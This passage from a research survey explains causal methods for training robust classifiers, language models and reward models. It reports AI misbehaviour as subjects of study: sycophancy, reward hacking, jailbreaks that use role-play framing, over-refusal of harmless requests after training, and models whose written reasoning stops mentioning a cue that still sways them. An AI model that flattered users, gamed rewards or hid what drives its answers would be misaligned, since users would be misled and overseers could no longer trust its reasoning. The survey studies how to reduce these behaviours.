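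For film reviews, the best generated edits were about as useful as human ones. They helped little for inference, probably because changing a logical relation is harder than changing tone. The stopping rule may also be a weakness. If the existing classifier relies on a proxy, editing the proxy can change the classifier's prediction without changing the text's meaning, so the new example gets the wrong label.

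The effect also depended on the task in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), where generated counterfactuals generally made topic classifiers more robust but made English inference models less so. The quality of the edits also matters. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a weaker method lowered accuracy on both datasets tested. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared ways of editing opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Edits from a simple prompt raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, and edits that passed validation raised it to 74.6%.

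Label-preserving edits need a different check, because they must remove the proxy without changing the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) represents each suspected proxy as a short program, such as a test for the word "never". The program confirms that an edit has removed the proxy, and a second language model judges whether the meaning has survived. The edits also showed which suspected proxies a network used. Of ten in inference data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, so correcting RoBERTa for all ten would have been partly unnecessary.

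A common failure with images is an edit that changes the classifier's output through noise people can't see. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, compared editing methods on a classifier that had to judge the brightness of a small square. The brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of training images. With one method, none of the edits both changed the prediction and made a real change to the image, and retraining on them brought no improvement. With another, 36% of edits did both, and retraining closed 89% of the gap between the original accuracy and 100%. The paper's own method closed up to 83% of the gap and produced about 64 images per second, while the most effective method took 50 seconds per image.

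Someone still has to decide which changes should affect the label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, reduces this to one decision per type of change instead of one per image. Its edits showed that a classifier of railway cars relied partly on the tracks. After a person marked the tracks as spurious, retraining raised average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

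Nearly all of these experiments use classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and many of the classifiers are small. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual data have received little attention in fine-tuning large language models. An open-ended answer has no label to flip or preserve, so developers have to compare the answers the model gives to each prompt in a pair, or have a reward model compare pairs of answers.

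## Can a language model be trained to ignore cues that should not matter?

Consistency training teaches a language model to respond the same way to a prompt with and without a cue that should not matter. The cue is often a user's opinion. For example, a model that picks option A in a multiple-choice question may switch to B if the user adds "I believe the answer is B". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users, even when they are wrong, sycophancy. The two versions of the prompt form a counterfactual pair, and the model's own answer to the version without the cue serves as the label. Developers therefore don't need to know the correct answer, and the method also works for open-ended text.

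### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the version known as BCT, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and save its response, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct.
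3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

The suggestion has to be random. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answer would still depend on the user's opinion.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which the only cue was a suggested answer, then tested it on new questions with this cue and eight others. The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the texts, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model received further training on its own answers to clean prompts.

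| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training on one cue also reduced the influence of most of the others, though by much less than that of the trained cue. It had almost no effect on the influence of text order, perhaps because there was no added wording for the model to learn to ignore. Training on 64 phrasings of the suggestion reduced the average effect of the held-out cues by 37%, compared with 20% for a single phrasing.

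### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that acts inside the network, activation consistency training (ACT). As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. ACT minimizes the average of

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

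where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. If the cue comes first, this stretch includes the whole question.

A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When the researchers overwrote a small model's activations on the cued prompt with those from the clean prompt, the model resisted the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time instead of 49%. ACT trains the model to produce similar activations without the overwriting.

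The next table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a cue changed by at most 2.5 points. ACT barely changed Gemini, the most capable model, which had the least room to improve. The questions were new, but the kind of cue was the same as in training, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of cues.

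Irpan and colleagues also treated jailbreaks as cues. A jailbreak is text wrapped around a harmful request to get a model to comply, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses. BCT lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer of a set of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. One likely reason is that the training data included only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak text, so that text always appeared with a refusal and became a new proxy for harmfulness. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests like these to the training data would help.

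### How far the effect reaches

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared BCT, ACT and two other consistency methods on the same data. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on suggested answers that always came before the question. All four methods made the models follow this cue less, but they had a weaker effect on five other kinds of cue, and BCT hardly changed how often Llama followed those. Chua and colleagues used more data, a different model and varied positions for the cue, which may explain their better result.

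Training was often much less effective when the cue was moved. Gupta and colleagues compared cues placed before the answer options with cues placed after them, which had influenced the original Llama about equally. ACT removed 82% of the wrong answers caused by cues before the options but only 17% of those caused by cues after them. When BCT training included cues in four positions, it also worked on cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it became half as effective on cues at the beginning.

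The training also left the mechanism behind cue following largely in place. In the original models, a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) carry much of a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. All this suggests that the models learned to give less weight to familiar cues in familiar places, rather than a general rule to answer questions on their merits.

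### When the clean answer is bad

BCT and ACT train the model to match its own behavior on the clean prompt, so they assume that this behavior is good. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers clean prompts badly could become consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had deliberately made sycophantic. In the fine-tuning data, users stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirmed it. A model could fit this data equally well by checking the arithmetic or by always agreeing. The resulting models often confirmed wrong answers.

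ACT then raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but this result varied so much between runs that it could be chance. Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean answers often already contained the sycophantic behavior. On Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy mainly in versions that hadn't had the usual training to be a helpful assistant. The same methods greatly reduced reward hacking, in which a model uses tricks to score well without doing the task. The outcome therefore depends on how the model behaved before this training, so developers have to check that first.

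Training a model to copy a whole response can also hide a cue's influence. A clean response never mentions the cue, so BCT penalizes any mention of it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still changed a model's answer after BCT, the model mentioned the cue in its written reasoning much less often than before. Someone reading that reasoning would be less likely to notice the cue's influence.

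Their alternative, rate matching, controls only how often a chosen behavior occurs. The model answers each version of a question many times, and each answer to the cued version earns

−(p − p_ref) × (T − p),

where p is the rate of the behavior with the cue, p_ref is the target rate, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model picks option B in 40% of its answers when the user suggests B and in 5% otherwise. An answer of B then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, while any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says about the user.

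Rate matching reduced the influence of held-out cues on Llama 3.1 8B as much as BCT did. It also reduced their influence on GPT-OSS-20B, whereas BCT on average did not. Both models mostly continued to mention the cues, except that GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue used in training less often. Rate matching takes a lot of computation because it needed 256 sampled answers per training question.

The target rate can also be an average over all versions of a prompt, so rate matching doesn't require a clean version. This is useful when every version contains some value of the feature, such as when one version comes from a woman and the other from a man.

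### Why ordinary rewards never compare the two prompts

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied such prompts in open-ended conversation. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts, such as requests for help choosing a mortgage, that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). In 1,737 of the pairs, the difference should not affect the answer. The two answers may use different names and pronouns, but their advice, depth and tone should be the same. This is looser than strict counterfactual invariance, which would require identical outputs.

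The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers (16 in this case), has a reward model score them, and standardizes each score:

standardized reward = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

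Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. Suppose three answers to the woman's prompt score 2, 4 and 6, and three to the man's prompt score 6, 8 and 10. GRPO converts both sets of scores to −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The man's answers scored 4 points higher, but the training signal does not reflect this difference because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

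Standardization in GRPO does remove one kind of bias, a preference that raises all the scores for a prompt equally. Demir and colleagues gave the reward model identical answers under both versions of a prompt, and the scores averaged about 0.24 higher when the prompt said the person was white or male.

But answers also scored better under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus favors some answers to a prompt over others, so standardization does not remove it. If the reward model gives a higher score to a mortgage explanation with a section on women's finances when a woman asks, and to a plain explanation when a man asks, GRPO will train the model to treat women and men differently.

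### Four ways to connect the prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four training objectives that link the two prompts. They left the reward model unchanged, although repairing it would be another approach.

**Response Matching** penalizes the model when its next-word probabilities differ between the two prompts, given the same answer so far. This is too strict because it penalizes harmless differences such as "he" and "she". It was also too weak to keep long answers alike. Paired answers started out similar, then diverged as the model inserted short remarks about race or gender.

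**Reward Symmetrization** scores each answer twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt, and averages the scores. Before the second scoring, a program swaps the demographic words in the answer, changing "she" to "he", for example, but leaving phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged. The average does not directly penalize unequal treatment, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 both times. This objective reduced stereotypes but produced paragraphs of unrequested commentary. One model explained mortgages to a man without mentioning gender, but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for women because of their lower incomes and career interruptions.

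**Reward Expectation Matching** penalizes the difference between the average scores of the two groups of answers:

½ × (average score for her answers − average score for his answers)².

Training lowers the reward for the better answers in the group with the higher average and raises it for the worse ones. It does the reverse in the other group. Demir and colleagues set the strength of this adjustment to 0.1, so if the averages differ by 0.8, an answer that scores 2 points above the rest of the higher group loses 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 of its standardized reward.

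The two averages are on different scales. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 points to every answer to one prompt would fit those comparisons equally well. Suppose the language model gives Black and white users the same answers, and the reward model scores them 0.24 higher for white users. This objective would count the 0.24 as unfairness and push the language model toward worse answers for white users and better ones for Black users.

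**Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** avoids this by comparing both groups of answers under the same prompt. Under the woman's prompt, the reward model scores the answers written for her and those written for the man, which the program first changes to refer to a woman. The objective penalizes the squared difference between the two averages, then does the same under the man's prompt. Any bonus the reward model gives to a whole prompt applies to both averages and cancels out. With the identical answers above, both differences would be zero. If her own answers average 6.0 under her prompt and his rewritten answers average 5.2, the difference of 0.8 must come from the answers.

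This objective did best on free-text answers. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary disclaimers, such as saying that a chef's training is the same for men and women. The word-swapping program cannot change names or subtler signs of a person's background.

### Helpfulness training increased the bias

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and more biased. Of the five models, it had the largest gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the lowest scores on all four measures of free-text answers. It recommended culturally competent support when asked about a Medicare plan for a Black grandmother, but not for a white grandmother.

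The four objectives reached about the same level of helpfulness with less bias, but bias still grew under all of them. Part of the increase may reflect the unusual starting model, which had been fine-tuned on text with no people in it and gave unbiased but unhelpful answers. The experiment covered one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The cause is probably more general, since any reward model that gives higher scores to answers tailored to irrelevant details would also push a language model toward bias.

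Forced-choice tests, in which the model picks from fixed answers, missed much of the problem. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than before training, even though its free-text answers got worse. Response Matching also did well on forced-choice tests and poorly in free text. When asked what a male change-management executive does, one of its models described an ordinary management job, but for a female executive it added promoting gender inclusion to the duties.

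Three language models scored the free-text answers. Each model saw one answer at a time and had to predict how it would read if the person's race or gender were different. Their scores agreed only moderately after correcting for chance, so a single score is not very reliable. The comparisons between training methods are more reliable because they average over many pairs.

### Cues that matter only sometimes

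A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions prefers B. The chance that B is right becomes

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%,

so the model should switch. A model that has learned to ignore opinions will stay with A.

Gupta and colleagues found this drawback in all four consistency methods. On questions that the models got wrong without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the objectives, because a model can minimize each of them by ignoring the cue. It also follows from the training examples. In 144 of the 239 BCT training questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma had given a different answer without the suggestion, so BCT trained it to reject the correct one.

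They tried to fix this by changing the targets. One variant moved the target toward the suggested answer, as if the user were right with a certain probability, and another used the correct label to keep, correct or discard each target. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also of wrong ones. Training a model with rewards for correct answers may work better than training it to copy targets. Gupta and colleagues cite reinforcement learning experiments in which half of the cues named the right answer, and the models maintained their performance when the cue was right.

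Race and gender also matter for some requests. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their pairs into three classes:

| Class | Pairs | Example | Desired behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Same content and tone |
| Dependent | 379 | A list of notable female or male filmmakers | Use the information |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable |

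They then trained on a mixture of data, using their objectives only for invariant pairs and ordinary rewards for dependent pairs and prompts without people. The resulting models answered new invariant prompts more consistently than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and still used race or gender when a request depended on it. This suggests that they had partly learned when race or gender should affect an answer. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching also did worse on multiple-choice questions where treating groups differently was correct.

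Someone has to decide before training which cues should matter. Demir and colleagues wrote a labeling policy with domain experts, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it to each pair. To label a pair dependent, the model had to name the specific content that should differ. It labeled unclear cases agnostic. The researchers acknowledge that these rules contain contestable value judgments. They plan to release the pairs but not their scoring rules, to avoid presenting their own view as the truth.

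People could reasonably disagree about many of the pairs. When a Black user asked how to save money, one model recommended workshops run by Black-led organizations, which some users would find useful and others patronizing. Mislabeling health questions could do more harm. If the policy labels a question invariant when a disease is more common in one group, training will remove a relevant warning, much as adjusting for a mediator removes part of a real effect.

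## Can causal methods make a reward model judge by the right features?

Demir and colleagues left their reward model as it was and changed how the policy learned from its scores. The alternative is to correct the reward model. Developers may use one reward model to train many policies, and if longer or more agreeable answers score higher, all of those policies will learn to produce them. The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their reward was correct, but a policy trained with a biased reward model can acquire a proxy goal by learning exactly what the reward encourages.

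To learn from comparisons, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of 2 points, for example, means an 88% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. It can therefore teach the model to give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answers, whether or not that feature was the reason for the preference.

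### Robots trained on preferences

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in three simulated robot tasks. For each task, a program generated 52,326 preferences by comparing recorded attempts using a known true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

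| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies trained on the learned reward scored very well by that reward, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by the learned reward and −27 by the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 by the learned reward and 129 by the true reward.

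In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance. For example, if the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, where d is how many centimeters the spoon is in front of the mouth, both give −10 at d = 10. But when the spoon is 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the robot maximizes the learned reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

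The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The policy then spun so much faster than any recorded attempt that the reward model gave it a large reward despite the small weight. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved this robot's performance. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model relied on a relevant input in the wrong way.

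More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies, and some with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for straying from the situations in the reward model's training data, but performance got even worse. When they hid the food's position from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view. Adjusting for proxies cannot make up for an intended feature that the reward model cannot observe.

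*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of causal confusion "reward confusion". In language models, the best-known proxies are answer length and agreement with the user.

### Measuring the effect of one attribute

If long answers get higher scores than short ones, the reward model may be responding to length or to something that long answers tend to have. Reber and colleagues designed their double rewriting to separate the two. If the first rewrite removes the attribute in question and the second restores it, the attribute's estimated effect is

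R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite),

where R is the reward model's score. For an answer without the attribute, the order of subtraction is reversed. Averaging over many answers gives the average effect.

The researchers tested the method by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not affect at all. They first added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate became more negative.

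For several leading reward models, comparing long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than rewriting answers twice did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The developers of one model had tried to remove an earlier model's length bias, but the new model had improved less than it appeared to and may have started to penalize complexity.

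*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of overcorrection in newer reward models. Each math question in the test had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. All five models tested had a significant gap between the two rates. An older model favored verbose answers, but several of the newest, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, penalized them. The verbose versions came from a single rewrite, so changes other than length may explain part of the gap.

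Fein and colleagues also describe a simple correction. They average a reward model's internal activations over verbose answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations h before the model computes its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The correction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. Sycophancy was harder to correct, apparently because no single direction captures it.

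### Editing one quality at a time

Crome, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind, starts from the qualities that should matter and leaves the proxies unnamed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe these steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
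2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. Each rewrite forms a training pair with its original, and the version with more of the quality counts as better.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, also appear under an unrelated question, where they count as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is uncertain or wrong.
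5. The final reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

Pairs labeled as ties discourage a reward model from rewarding features that merely change along with the intended quality. Suppose a rewrite makes an explanation of photosynthesis clearer but also 50 words longer. A reward model could learn to score the rewrite higher for its clarity or for its length. If both versions are instead given as answers to a question about tax law, they are equally useless and should score the same. A reward model that rewards length for its own sake still scores the longer one higher, and training on the tie penalizes that difference.

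If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

Σ −log σ(Δ) over pairs with a better answer + λ × Σ −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over ties.

The first sum pushes the better answer's score up. Each term in the second is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 if either answer leads by 2 points. The experiments used λ = 1. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would encourage large differences and is presumably a slip.)

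A reward model could satisfy all of these ties and still prefer longer answers in ordinary use, by rewarding length only when an answer fits the question. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties under the original question, which they made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content but not its style. These worked best on reWordBench, a test with paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Training with every type of tie did better than training without ties.

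The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. "Hard chat" covers conversations where the better answer is hard to identify.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
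| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's largest gains over RRM were 5.5 points in average score and 12.4 points in safety. (The abstract gives 5.4 and 13.2.) In some of the chat comparisons, Crome scored up to 3.3 points lower than RRM.

To see whether these gains led to better answers, the researchers used best-of-N selection, which samples several answers to each prompt from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. With 4 samples, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 samples, the figures were 45% and 22%. The two reward models disagreed more often as the number of samples grew, but Crome won about two thirds of the cases that weren't ties at both settings, so its advantage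 stayed about the same with more optimization.

### Penalizing a known proxy

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, require developers to name the proxy and measure it in every answer. For length, they sort the answers into bins and add a penalty to the ordinary preference loss:

λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′), summed over all pairs of bins.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The researchers tested both of Veitch and colleagues' penalties, the overall penalty and the within-label (or "conditional") penalty. The labels are "preferred" and "rejected".

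To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data and used them to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.7% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers. The overall penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

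How the researchers built the data may explain the difference. They added the phrase according to the label, so the conditional penalty is the right one, as it was for reviews whose star rating shapes the text.

The experiment measured only reliance on a phrase, not a tendency to endorse mistakes, because the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer. A policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would also have counted as a success.

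The conditional penalty was less successful in a test on film reviews, where a topic such as music or comedy was the proxy for a positive opinion. It reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic from 74% to 58%, while the overall penalty raised it to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties greatly increased accuracy. When the proxy is length, either penalty could remove real quality from the scores if better answers need more words. This is again the problem of adjusting for a mediator.

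### Separating features without naming the proxy

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that aims to avoid naming either the proxies or the intended qualities. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part feeds into the score, and a penalty limits how much information it carries. A second predictor is trained to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that impossible. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, which keeps the network from discarding information.

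It is unclear why this should identify causes. If people preferred longer answers in the training data, length would help predict their preferences, so training would push information about length out of the non-causal part and could leave it in the causal part. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and it favors simple features, which may well be proxies. The names of the two parts therefore describe what the researchers hope each will contain, which the training objective doesn't guarantee.

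CausalRM nonetheless did well in experiments, including after policy training. The table shows results on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the reward model's representation.

| Reward model | Accuracy at picking the preferred solution | Policy's accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
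| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model at picking solutions, but the policy trained with it did 19.8 points worse. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the policy's true accuracy, while CausalRM's predicted reward continued to move with it.

Yang and colleagues also added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in dialogue data. On test pairs where the phrase appeared equally often in both kinds of answer, the ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. CausalRM lost 1.7 points, and InfoRM, which also limits information but doesn't split the representation, lost 4.0.

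Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that an answer combines two independent ingredients, the intention behind the prompt and everything else, such as tone and padding. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each prompt in the decoder's training data comes with four answers by different writers, so that their individual styles tend to cancel out. The reconstruction error s then measures how poorly an answer reflects its prompt. The reward model trains on

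−log σ(r_c − r_r + k(s_c − s_r)),

where c stands for the chosen answer, r for the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the correction. In effect, this subtracts k × s from the score that ordinary training would produce.

The decoder gave preferred answers a lower error than longer or more sycophantic rewrites of them 87.7% of the time. It was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it adds information that the preference labels don't contain. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss wrong answers that stay on topic.

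On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model from 83.2% to 86.8%, but accuracy in safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The correction penalizes a refusal to explain how to make a weapon, because the refusal reflects the prompt's intention poorly. The researchers limit this problem by switching the correction off in extreme cases. They did not train a policy on the new reward model. In best-of-8 selection, the responses it chose had a 41.0% win rate against GPT-4, the same as those chosen by the ordinary reward model, but were slightly shorter. After adjusting for length, the win rate was 49.9% with the new reward model and 48.3% with the ordinary one.

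### Stronger optimization

Best-of-N selection is a weak test of a reward model because it can only choose among answers that the language model already writes fairly often. Reinforcement learning can make rare answers common, so it can expose errors in the reward model that selection from 8 or 32 samples would not.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change in either case, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the problem.

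Part of the mechanism follows from the usual objective in this kind of training, which rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original policy. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of answer with the following invented probabilities. The reward model adds 1 point for length and 1 point for a confident tone, and β is 1.

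| Kind of answer | Original policy | Trained with both bonuses | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Short and confident | 40% | 36% | 58% |

Removing the length bonus reduces the share of long answers from 61% to 36% but raises the share of confident ones from 61% to 73%, even though the confidence bonus stays the same. The length bonus had indirectly favored hedged answers, because most of this policy's long answers are hedged. An audit of the reward model would correctly find that the length bias had disappeared and the confidence bias had not changed.

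Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, overcorrected for it or shifted the model's reliance to another proxy, even if the evaluators know the true reward of every answer in the set. The trained policy produces a different mix of answers, and the fixed set does not show what that mix will be. None of 30 published methods for reducing such biases came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. The researchers recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

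By this standard, the RewardBench gains from Crome and from Lu and colleagues' method are weak evidence of what a policy would learn from the resulting reward models. The evidence for CausalRM is better because Yang and colleagues tracked true accuracy throughout policy training on math problems, but they measured CausalRM's sensitivity to length on a fixed set of answers.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in choosing how strongly to correct for length. The uncorrected reward favored short answers, and training on it shortened the policy's answers by 35.2%. With progressively stronger corrections, length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The policy exploited whatever dependence on length remained, in either direction, and no setting produced a substantial, lasting gain in accuracy.

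### When the source of the labels shares the bias

All of these methods need a source of information about what makes an answer good, and that source may be biased. In Crome, the source is largely the language model that lists the qualities and rewrites the answers. If that model favors a confident tone, it may list confidence as a quality and produce pairs in which the more confident answer counts as better. Training on these pairs would strengthen the reward model's use of confidence as a proxy for quality. The ties would not prevent this, because the reward model could still favor a confident tone when the answers are relevant.

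The quality of this language model matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, Crome's average advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method does more than pass on the stronger model's knowledge. That is reasonable, but a weaker model is not necessarily more biased, and they did not test the effect of using a model with a known bias.

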